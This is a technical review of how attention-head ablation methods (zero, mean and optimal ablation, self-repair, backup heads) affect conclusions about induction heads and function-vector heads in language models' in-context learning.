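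Optimal ablation has its own weaknesses. Li and Janson note that the constant may activate a mechanism the intact model didn't rely on, so the method would understate what the head normally does. Some heads may also have no neutral output, in which case some spoofing remains. Each head also needs its own optimisation, so repeating the Olsson study's ablations of the small attention-only models would take about 50,000 of them.

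Zeros would be a fair replacement in a model trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, because such a model learns to treat a zero as missing information. But it also learns to spread the same work over many components, so each one looks less important.

### Which texts and positions go into the average

Mean ablation keeps whatever the reference texts have in common, so the choice of reference determines what information the ablation removes. Averaging over all positions removes everything that varies, including any tendency for the head's output to change late in a text. Averaging separately at each position keeps that tendency and removes only the differences between texts.

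This can change the result for the token-loss difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a head's output is a single number with an average of 2 at position 50 and 6 at position 500. An induction head might behave like this, because there is more to copy later on. Suppose the variance between texts is 1 at position 50 and 9 at position 500, and that the average over the whole text is 5.5. With the same rule as before, replacing the output with a constant c raises the average loss by

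0.01 × [variance + (c − average at that position)²]

The three replacements then give:

| Replacement | δ(50) | δ(500) | Change in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.40 |
| Average over all positions | 0.13 | 0.09 | +0.04 |
| Average at each position | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |

Depending on the ablation method, the same head appears to produce a large part of the improvement, slightly reduce it, or produce a small part of it. The overall average gives a positive number because most positions in a long text are late, so the average is close to the head's normal output at position 500 but far from its output at position 50. Substituting the average therefore does more harm at position 50. Real heads don't follow such a simple rule, but an overall average will often match a head's output better at late positions than at early ones.

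Separate averages for each position are easy to compute if all the texts are long enough, since 10,000 texts give 10,000 outputs at every position. But these averages preserve part of the head's contribution, such as anything useful it writes at position 500 on every text.

Mean ablation can also miss a head's role if the average comes from prompts for the task being tested. Todd and colleagues built their function vectors from such averages, so replacing a head's output with its same-task average leaves the task information in place, and the head may look unimportant. An average over many tasks removes what distinguishes them but may still indicate that the text is a list of examples.

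Yin and Steinhardt ablate heads using their average outputs over few-shot task prompts, but they measure the token-loss difference on the Pile, which is mostly ordinary text. If they used the same averages in both tests, the ablated heads' outputs may have indicated a few-shot prompt in the middle of an article. This is less worrying because they report that their findings hold with other ablation methods. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* avoids the mismatch by using averages from natural text when it measures loss on 10,000 web documents.

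### Which positions to ablate

The usual procedure removes a head at every position. This also removes the information the head stored at earlier positions for heads in later layers to use, so the loss at position 500 can rise because the head's output is missing at position 20.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, explain how this can lead researchers to mislabel a head. They give the model a string of random tokens, then repeat all of it except the last token, which the model has to supply. Removing a previous-token head everywhere erases the information it added to the first copy, which the induction head needs to find the right token. The probability of that token then falls, much as it does without the induction head. Someone who identified induction heads by this effect alone would therefore count the previous-token head as one too.

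Şahin and colleagues therefore ablate each head only at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The marks in the first copy stay intact, and ablating a head has an effect only if the head acts at that position. They use mean ablation, with averages over 10,000 samples from the Pile. In a normally trained model with a billion parameters, they find that two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lower the probability of the right token.

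The same issue affects position loss curves. Removing a head at every position disturbs ten times as many positions before token 500 as before token 50. A head in an early layer might, for example, help join the pieces of a name into one word. It moves information over only a token or two, but removing it degrades the model's representations of the whole context. That probably raises the loss more at position 500, where the model has more context to use, so the token-loss difference may fall as it would if the head carried information over long distances.

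An analyst can separate the two effects by ablating the head only at the position where the model makes the prediction. This needs a separate run for each position of interest, which takes a lot of compute for a whole curve but not for the token-loss difference, which uses only two positions. Ablating the head at every other position instead shows how much the prediction depends on the head's output at earlier positions.

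### Changing where a head attends

Experimenters can also intervene one step earlier, on the attention scores that determine where the head attends. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) do this in two ways in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. Their version of zero ablation sets all of a head's scores to minus infinity. A softmax over such scores is undefined, so the software has to treat the resulting weights as zeros, and the head writes nothing. Their version of mean ablation replaces every score with the mean score, so the head attends equally to every token so far.

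Spreading a head's attention equally over all earlier tokens removes its attention pattern but leaves its OV circuit working. The head still writes an average of what it would have copied from each token, which can carry information about the topic. In an induction head, the token that should be copied normally gets most of the attention. With equal attention, it gets about 0.2% when there are 500 tokens of context and 2% when there are 50, so this method removes less of the head's function early in a text than late.

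Bajaj and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated a word from the middle of the list, and recorded the model's probability for the word that had followed it the first time. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders.

The largest effect was in the base version of Gemma 2. The intact model gave the following word a probability of 7.1%. Zero ablation of the 20 heads with the highest induction scores only lowered this to 5.3%, but ablating the top 30 lowered it to 0.2%, the same as guessing evenly among the 500 words. Removing 30 other heads as a control lowered it to 2.2%. In the other models, removing control heads usually raised the probability. The control heads weren't a fully random sample, because Bajaj and colleagues excluded the 300 heads with the highest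 induction scores.

A second experiment shows that the number of heads matters as well. The models were given ten lists of letters and had to repeat the last one in order. Instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 normally moved on to the correct next letter 98% of the time. Removing 50 induction heads reduced this to 28%, while removing 50 other heads reduced it only to 90%. Removing 100 heads reduced it to 12% for induction heads and 21% for other heads, but this damaged the model so much that the comparison revealed little about induction.

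In the first experiment, equal attention gave similar results to zero ablation, but the probability of the following word fell less. This could mean that zeros cause more spoofing or that equal attention leaves some useful information in place, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

### Which results hold under different methods

The most extensive check is in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026). They identified the heads and MLPs that seemed to matter for each of six tasks, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They set these components to zero, measured the fall in accuracy, and then repeated this with mean ablation, using a separate average at each position. The falls in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.90 to 0.97, and at 0.80 to 0.98 for sets of individual MLP neurons.

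The average size of the effect hardly changed either. With one method of choosing components, removing them lowered accuracy by 56% of the intact model's accuracy under zero ablation and 59% under mean ablation, after subtracting the drop from removing a random set of the same size and type. This seems to conflict with the large differences that Li and Janson found. A likely reason is that zeroing random components also causes spoofing, so the subtraction cancels part of that effect.

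The main conclusion also held under both methods. Removing the components chosen for one task hurt performance on that task about as much as removing those chosen for another task. The difference was 0.7 percentage points under zero ablation and 1.6 under mean ablation.

The choice of components made much more difference than the choice of replacement. Li and Subramani used two standard methods to select components, and the two sets for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. The study is weaker evidence about attention heads than about MLPs, because MLPs made up more than 90% of some of the sets.

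In a smaller test limited to heads, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on the problems fell by 41% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36% when they were replaced with averages, a difference well within the variation between samples. Removing five random heads lowered performance by about 6%. The choice between full and pattern-preserving ablation may also matter less than expected, since *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results with both.

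Comparisons between groups of heads with more similar effects are less reliable. In a pilot test on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, Park and colleagues used mean ablation on two groups of five heads. One group had become active during training for reasoning, and the other came from the original model. Removing either group lowered the score on a mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50. They chose zero ablation for their main experiments, partly because mean ablation often showed only weak differences between groups of heads.

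That reason isn't very convincing, because the two groups may contribute about equally, and a method that separates them more clearly isn't necessarily more accurate. In the main experiments, zeroing the heads associated with trivia questions reduced the same model's scores to zero on all four reasoning tests. This could mean that the model needs these heads for everything, or that the zeros disrupted later layers. Park and colleagues are suitably cautious, and treat a large effect as evidence only that the model needs the heads when the alternative is complete removal.

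Results also vary more when researchers keep a few heads and ablate all the others. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how models adapt to languages with little training data, used zero ablation to confirm that removing its selected heads harms performance. Removing one comparison group of heads did far less harm, yet a model kept much of its accuracy when that group was the only one left. The paper suggests that different heads can perform the same function, or that ablating the other heads removed interference.

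The finding that a few induction heads matter much more than random heads is therefore fairly safe, but exact shares of an improvement and rankings of heads with similar effects are much less so. In the small attention-only models, the claim that induction heads produce *some* of the token-loss difference probably doesn't depend on ablating with zeros. The claims that they produce *almost all* of it and that removing most other heads increases it are more likely to depend on it, because spoofing could be stronger at one position than at the other. Repeating those ablations with a separate average at each position would test both claims with little extra work.

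## Can other components hide or exaggerate the effect of an ablation?

Even with an ideal replacement value, an ablation only measures the effect of removing a component while all the others are still in place. If another head can do the same job, the loss barely changes. If several heads depend on each other, each can look responsible for the whole improvement.

### Redundant heads and heads that work in sequence

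In these two invented examples, heads A and B together lower the late loss by 0.20 nats. The table gives the rise in loss after each removal:

| Removed | Either head alone can supply the gain | The gain needs both heads |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0.20 |
| B only | 0 | 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sum of the two separate effects | 0 | 0.40 |

The heads in the middle column are redundant, so ablating each one separately would make both appear to contribute nothing. The heads in the right-hand column work in sequence, like a previous-token head and an induction head, so their separate effects add up to twice the gain.

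The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, divides the gain among the heads by averaging each head's contribution over all possible orders of removal. If the heads are redundant, removing A has no effect when A goes first and reduces the gain by 0.20 when it goes second. If they work in sequence, the two effects are swapped. A's average is 0.10 in both cases, and so is B's, so their shares add up to 0.20.

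*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies this to attention heads by giving each head a gate that switches it on or off:

Shapley value of head h = average over all orders of [V(A with h) − V(A)]

Here A is the set of heads already on, and V(A) is the model's performance with those heads on minus its performance with none on. For per-token loss, V would be the reduction in loss.

An analyst can't tell from a value of 0.10 whether removing the head alone would do no harm or eliminate the whole gain. The average also includes some badly damaged models, because in half of all orders at least half of the other heads are missing when a given head's turn comes. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so there are about 10^43 possible sets of the other 143. That is far too many to test, so an analyst can only sample them.

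The interaction between two heads, their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, does distinguish the two cases. It is +0.20 for the redundant pair and −0.20 for the pair in sequence. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured such interactions in GPT-2 small, with the same kind of two-name prompt that Li and Janson used. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and later heads use this information to steer the model away from that name. All 36 pairs with one head of each kind had negative interactions. The researchers also found signs of redundancy. One head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 logits after they ablated the *name movers*, the heads that normally copy the right name into the output.

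### Direct, indirect and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses three terms from causal inference to describe what an ablation changes. The *direct effect* is the change in the model's output when one component is ablated and every other component keeps its normal output. The *total effect* also includes the responses of later components. The *indirect effect* is the change in the model's output when the component keeps its normal output but later components are given the outputs they would have had after the ablation.

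The change in loss after a full ablation measures the total effect. Pattern-preserving ablation measures something between the direct and total effects, because it blocks only some of the responses of later components. A previous-token head has a small direct effect and a large total effect, since it affects the loss mostly through the induction head.

Researchers usually measure direct effects in logits rather than loss, because contributions to the logits add up if the final normalisation stays fixed.

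### Self-repair

When later components partly make up for a missing head, its total effect can be much smaller than its direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair on the logit of the right token:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to that logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the right token had a probability of 0.5 and the other logits stayed the same, the loss would rise by 0.10 nats instead of the 0.28 nats it would rise by without self-repair.

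McGrath and colleagues found a lot of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token the intact model ranked highest. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected of causing self-repair, can't be the only cause.

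Because removing a whole layer is drastic and recalling facts is a narrow task, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens of the Pile for most models. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the prediction improved without the head.

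Some of this needs no other head or MLP. Removing a head tends to shorten the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller factor, S′ instead of S, and everything left in the stream becomes larger. For a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

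Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers. The figure is rough because it covers only the top 2% of tokens, and because they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, as the averages without those limits were too extreme to interpret.

The 30% probably also overstates how much rescaling limits the rise in loss, because rescaling raises the logits of strong wrong candidates too. Suppose the strongest wrong candidate in the example has a logit of 12 and the head doesn't affect it directly. Rescaling raises that logit by 0.24, and the right token's lead falls from 3 to 2.55, which is 90% of the fall we would expect without any self-repair.

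Neurons in later MLPs can also cause self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons that behave like this. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron, out of 11,008 in the layer, offset 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In the example above, the direct effect of 1 is misleading because it leaves out the neuron's response. The ablation isn't really hiding anything, since the head and that response together add only 0.3 in the intact model.

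### Backup heads

A backup head is a bigger problem for attribution, because it contributes little until another head is missing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested known backup heads in GPT-2 small, again on the task with two names. They measured the right name's lead over the wrong one, which was 2.57 logits in the intact model:

| Heads set to zero | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
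|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group seems to matter much by itself, but removing both does about twice as much damage as the separate effects suggest.

After the name movers were ablated, the backup heads' direct contribution to the lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. When Gong and colleagues held the backup heads at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond, the lead fell by a further 0.57. The contribution of the remaining 133 heads rose by about as much as the backups' did, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the known backups account for only about half of the compensation from heads. Rescaling doesn't explain most of the backups' response, because they kept about 80% of the increase in their ablation effects when the normalisation factors were frozen.

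It is less clear whether induction heads have backups of this kind. Rushing and Nanda say that induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, but call their evidence anecdotal. Gong and colleagues removed the top four induction heads from eight other models, along with the ten heads whose ablation effects grew most once those four were missing. On repeated random tokens, this did between 1.9 and 22 times as much harm as removing the same four heads along with ten random ones. In three of the models, however, removing the next ten induction heads did more harm than removing the ten selected ones. Many heads evidently contribute to induction, but some of them may have been doing so before the top four were removed.

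### Removing induction heads from six models

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows how much the effect of removing a few induction heads can vary between models. Each text in the test has 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and

gain = mean loss on the first copy − mean loss on the second copy

In GPT-2 small this is 12.61 − 0.21 = 12.40 nats. It measures literal copying, so it isn't comparable with the token-loss difference of about 0.4 nats on ordinary text.

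Wang replaced the outputs of the five strongest induction heads in each model with their averages. The same paper also uses the models' weights to sort heads into communities, according to how well the directions that one head writes to match those that another reads from. It then ablates the community that contains most of the five induction heads. The table gives the percentage of the gain that each removal destroyed:

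| Model | Five induction heads | Whole community (number of heads) | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads, matched by size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 94.7 (30) | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 93.4 (47) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6 | 108.5 (184) | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7 | 101.3 (32) | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0 | 86.2 (25) | 27.4 | 6.9 |
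| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3 | 97.1 (443) | 90.5 | 2.9 |

Removing the five induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain. The random sets in the table are as large as the community, so they are not a control for removing five heads. Wang reports a control with five random heads only for GPT-2 small. Removing them destroyed a median of 0.5% of the gain and at most 1.4%, so the five induction heads clearly matter in that model.

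The low figures for the two larger GPT-2 models suggest that other heads can do the copying. They don't show that these heads became more active, because a larger model may have more induction heads to begin with. Five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in GPT-2 large. The number of heads can't be the whole explanation, though, since Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads and still lost 41.3%.

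Predictions can also change noticeably even when the percentage is low. In GPT-2 large, removing the five heads raised the loss on the second copy from 0.24 to 0.59 nats, so the typical probability of the right token fell from 79% to 55%. The increase in loss is only 3.6% of the gain because the gain is more than 12 nats.

Smaller groups within the GPT-2 small community show both redundancy and dependence. Removing its main previous-token head destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and removing the 24 other heads that aren't among the top five induction heads destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%. Some of the 24 can probably supply the information that normally comes from the previous-token head.

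Removing only the five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of the gain, and removing only these 25 heads destroyed 72.9%. These effects add up to 134%, but removing the whole community destroyed only 94.7%. We would expect this if the induction heads depend on the others. It is also partly a ceiling effect, since a model can't lose much more than all of its gain.

### Large groups and their controls

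Removing more heads makes it harder for others to compensate, but it also damages the model in general. The community in GPT-2 large is about a quarter of all the heads, and removing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. The loss on the second copy became higher than on the first, which is why the removal destroyed more than all of the gain (108.5%). In GPT-2 small, removing the community raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, and removing the five induction heads raised it by 0.09.

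Random controls should reveal general damage, and they do in GPT-Neo, where removing 32 random heads destroyed most of the gain. The result for the community is therefore weak evidence about induction, and Wang treats this model as a caveat.

Matching a control to the community by layer can force the two to overlap. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so those layers don't have enough other heads for a separate control. Wang filled the gaps with heads from the community itself, which made up 222 of the control's 443 heads. Ablating this control destroyed 90.5% of the gain, but much of that could come from the overlap. Ablating random heads from outside the community, chosen regardless of layer, destroyed 2.9%. This second control has no overlap, but it takes fewer heads from the layers where the community is concentrated. A smaller target group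 would allow a control that matches it by layer without overlapping.

Controls can also match the amount of damage an ablation does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and overall change in the output. They then removed either the name movers or one of the matched sets, and ranked the remaining heads by how much their ablation effects grew. When the name movers were removed, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. When a matched set was removed, this fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. So the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general.

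Removing more heads doesn't always do more harm. On the task with two names, ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit in GPT-2 small lowered the right name's lead over the other name by about 4.8 logits, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the contribution of the 118 heads outside the circuit, even as a group, depends on whether the circuit is present. These heads add 1.44 logits to the lead when the circuit is intact but reduce it by 1.08 when the circuit is missing.

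### What a small effect implies

A head may contribute to a prediction even if removing it has little effect, because the rest of the model can do almost as well without it on the texts tested. Replacing the output of one name mover in GPT-2 small with its output on a prompt with other names lowered the correct name's lead by only 0.29 logits. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues did the reverse, putting the head's normal output into a run on the other prompt, the lead rose by 2.58 logits. The head had the largest effect of any in this reverse test but ranked twelfth in the ordinary one. Across all heads, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

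Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about using ablation to find important heads. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they usually still stand out even when self-repair hides part of their effect. That seems right, but it doesn't show what share of an improvement each head produces. To estimate that, an analyst would at least need to remove a head together with its likely substitutes and compare the joint effect with the separate ones.

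Self-repair could also change the token-loss difference if it is stronger at some positions than at others. Suppose that without self-repair, removing a head would raise the loss by 0.05 nats at position 50 and by 0.25 at position 500. The token-loss difference would fall by 0.20. If other components offset 60% of the harm at position 500 and none at position 50, the difference would fall by only 0.05. McGrath and colleagues list the role of sequence length in self-repair as an open question.

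Olsson and colleagues' results for small attention-only models are fairly well protected from this problem, because only the final normalisation can respond when a last-layer induction head is removed. In their 40-layer model, many later layers could compensate, so a small effect from removing one induction head would be much weaker evidence that the head is unimportant.

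## Are the heads that lower late-token loss also the heads behind few-shot learning?

An ablation result also depends on what the experimenter measures. Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small models and measured the loss along ordinary text. But a head that lowers this loss may not matter for few-shot learning. Later studies removed induction heads from larger models and measured few-shot accuracy, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

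### The case for induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They scored every head on prefix matching, then replaced the outputs of the top-scoring 1% or 3% of heads with their average outputs on ordinary prose. In Llama, 1% is about ten of the 1,024 heads. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

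They designed some of the tasks so that the models couldn't know the answers from training. In one, the model has to label "X H X H" as "Foo" because it repeats a pair of letters, and "Z E W F" as "Bar" because it doesn't. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". Without examples, the models are right about half the time on tasks with two labels. The table gives their accuracy in percent with ten examples, or 20 for the task with four labels:

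| Task and model | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, Llama | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Repeated letters, InternLM2 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, two labels, Llama | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, two labels, InternLM2 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels, Llama | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
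| Word pairs, four labels, InternLM2 | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing 1% of heads lowered accuracy most for Llama on repeated letters, by about 32 percentage points. Removing 3% lowered it by about 40 points, almost to chance. In every row, removing random heads lowered accuracy much less.

Literal copying can't explain the results for word pairs with two labels. When the query was "mango shark", for instance, Crosbie and Shutova left "mango monkey" out of the prompt's examples, so the model had to match categories rather than words.

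They also tested the models on ordinary language tasks, measuring the gain from examples (accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none). On a task about whether sentences are subjective, removing induction heads (1% of all heads) cut Llama's gain by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads. On film reviews the gain fell by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. The exception for Llama was a hate-speech task, where removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

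In another test, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. Blocking this attention in 1% of heads lowered Llama's accuracy on repeated letters to 65.3%, nearly as low as when they removed the heads. In InternLM2, blocking it in 3% of heads lowered accuracy to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when they removed those heads.

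This is good evidence that the heads work by attending the way induction heads do. It doesn't show that they then copy a token, because the blocking also stops the final colon, where the model answers, from attending to the examples' labels. A head that carries information about the task would need those labels too. In the small Pythia models studied in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, the heads that support the right answer give 34–52% of their attention to such labels.

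Crosbie and Shutova say their experiments can't show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved. They also didn't check whether the heads they removed had high function-vector scores.

### Twelve models scored on both measures

Yin and Steinhardt checked this in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They gave every head a prefix-matching score and a function-vector score. The function-vector score is the measure Todd and colleagues used to find function-vector heads, the rise in the right answer's probability. They measured it on 26 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

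They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks they hadn't used to select heads, so a head couldn't look important just because it had been selected on the same task. They measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts from the Pile.

The top 2% of heads by function-vector score were mostly different from the top 2% by prefix-matching score, which measures induction. In seven of the models the two groups had no head in common, and in the rest they overlapped by 5–15%. But the scores were related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

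Yin and Steinhardt first removed between 1% and 20% of heads by rank alone. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still did more harm than removing random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. As more heads were removed, the two sets overlapped more and the effects of removing them became more similar.

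### Ablation with exclusion

To separate the two groups, Yin and Steinhardt used *ablation with exclusion*. To remove n induction heads:

1. Rank all heads by function-vector score and set aside the top 2%.
2. Rank the remaining heads by prefix-matching score.
3. Remove the top n of these.

In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, removing 5% as induction heads means setting aside the 20 strongest function-vector heads and then removing the 51 best prefix-matchers among the rest. To remove function-vector heads instead, the researchers swapped the two scores, setting aside the best prefix-matchers first and then removing the strongest function-vector heads among the rest.

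With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest, 70-million-parameter model, the two groups had similar effects.

By contrast, in models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither induction heads nor function-vector heads had a clearly larger effect on the token-loss difference than random heads. In models with more than 345 million, removing induction heads changed the difference more than removing function-vector heads did, but this gap shrank as the models grew. The largest models tested had about 7 billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether the gap persists in much larger ones.

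Yin and Steinhardt conclude that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, and that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads that were both induction and function-vector heads. They think their results differ from those studies mainly because of the choice of measure.

However, exclusion leaves some of the effect unassigned. Suppose a model answers 80% of queries correctly and has five heads that score high on both measures. Removing all the induction heads lowers accuracy to 55%, but keeping these five leaves it at 79%. With exclusion, the measured effect of induction heads would then be only one point. This would mean that the model can do without the heads that only do induction as long as the best function-vector heads remain. But the five mixed heads might still rely on induction to find the relevant examples.

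Compensation could also contribute, because the heads kept in the model by the exclusion may be the ones best able to make up for the removed heads. Removing both groups together would help test this.

The function-vector score is also closer to the outcome being tested. It measures a head's causal effect on few-shot answers, although on other tasks, while the prefix-matching score only measures attention on random tokens. This gives heads selected by the function-vector score an advantage in a test of few-shot accuracy. A more even comparison would select induction heads by how much removing them harms copying.

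The choice of tasks may also explain part of the disagreement. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks use relations that a model learned in training, such as a country and its capital, so it can retrieve the answer from its weights once it has identified the task. Crosbie and Shutova's labels are arbitrary, so the model has to infer from the examples which label goes with which pattern, which probably makes matching more important. Running Crosbie and Shutova's tasks with exclusion would show how much of the drop comes from heads with high function-vector scores.

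### Effects at every position

Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated the comparison with exclusion in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They used three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale, all of which apply 36 layers to each token:

- The dense model has 36 separate layers throughout training.
- The depth-grown model started with four layers. The researchers repeatedly copied the middle four until it had 36, and the copies then trained separately.
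- The looped model has ten layers, a block of eight that runs twice, and ten more. It has only 28 separate layers and about 2.45 billion parameters.

All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. In each, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more. This matches Yin and Steinhardt's results.

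Removing larger numbers of induction heads also hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the dense one. How much a model depends on these heads therefore seems to vary with its design as well as its size. Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the variation could be due to chance.

They also plotted the ablation effect at each position with 9% of the heads removed. Removing function-vector heads has a larger effect than removing induction heads just after the first few tokens, but then it largely levels off while the effect of removing induction heads keeps growing.

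In the grown and looped models, the two curves eventually cross, so induction heads matter more for late tokens. In the dense model, the curves don't cross within the 4,096-token context, so function-vector heads contribute more to late predictions as well as to few-shot performance, even though removing induction heads lowers the token-loss difference more.

### Why the token-loss difference can miss a head

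These results for the dense model may look inconsistent, but they follow from the identity in the section on ablation:

change in token-loss difference = δ(50) − δ(500)

Here δ is the rise in loss at each position when the heads are missing. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Heads removed | δ(50) | δ(500) | Change in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
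| Induction heads | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

Removing the function-vector heads raises the loss more at both positions, but removing the induction heads lowers the token-loss difference nearly five times as much. If removing the function-vector heads raised the loss by 0.30 nats at both positions, the token-loss difference would not change.

A group of heads can therefore matter a lot to prediction but barely change the token-loss difference. This may be why Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads had relatively little effect on that difference. The explanation is an inference from both studies, because Yin and Steinhardt report the difference rather than the effect at each position, and Kapl and colleagues studied other models. Plotting δ at every position for Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models would test it.

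The two effects may have different shapes because a function-vector head supplies information that the model can infer early and uses throughout, while an induction head has more to copy as the context grows. Neither study tested this directly.

Kapl and colleagues also removed the heads at different positions in the two tests. They replaced the heads' outputs at every position when measuring loss, but only at the end of the prompt and during answer generation when measuring few-shot performance. The few-shot test therefore leaves out whatever the heads do while the model reads the examples, so an induction head that helps connect an example with its label could look unimportant.

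### More gain from context, but a higher loss

The looped model improved more from early to late tokens than the dense model, but its loss was higher throughout the context. The grown model also predicted early tokens worse than the dense model, but it caught up around position 1,000 and did better after that.

The looped model has fewer parameters, so its higher loss isn't surprising. Its gain may be larger partly because its poor start left more room to improve.

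Few-shot results don't simply follow the loss either. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the looped model was more accurate than the dense model with zero to eight examples, though the gap had nearly closed at eight. Across nine multiple-choice benchmarks with five examples each, the looped model averaged 60.5% and the dense model 61.3%.

The measures also moved in opposite directions during training. Few-shot performance improved in all three models, while the token-loss difference fell because predictions improved more for early tokens than for late ones. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the difference stayed at about 0.4 nats after its early rise. In either case, the difference would be a poor measure of how well a model is learning to use examples.

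### What few-shot accuracy combines

To answer a few-shot query correctly, a model has to recognise which labels are possible and choose the right one. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that contribute to each ability. Their *task-recognition heads* write strongly in the directions the model uses to produce the possible labels. Their *task-learning heads* favour the right label over the wrong ones.

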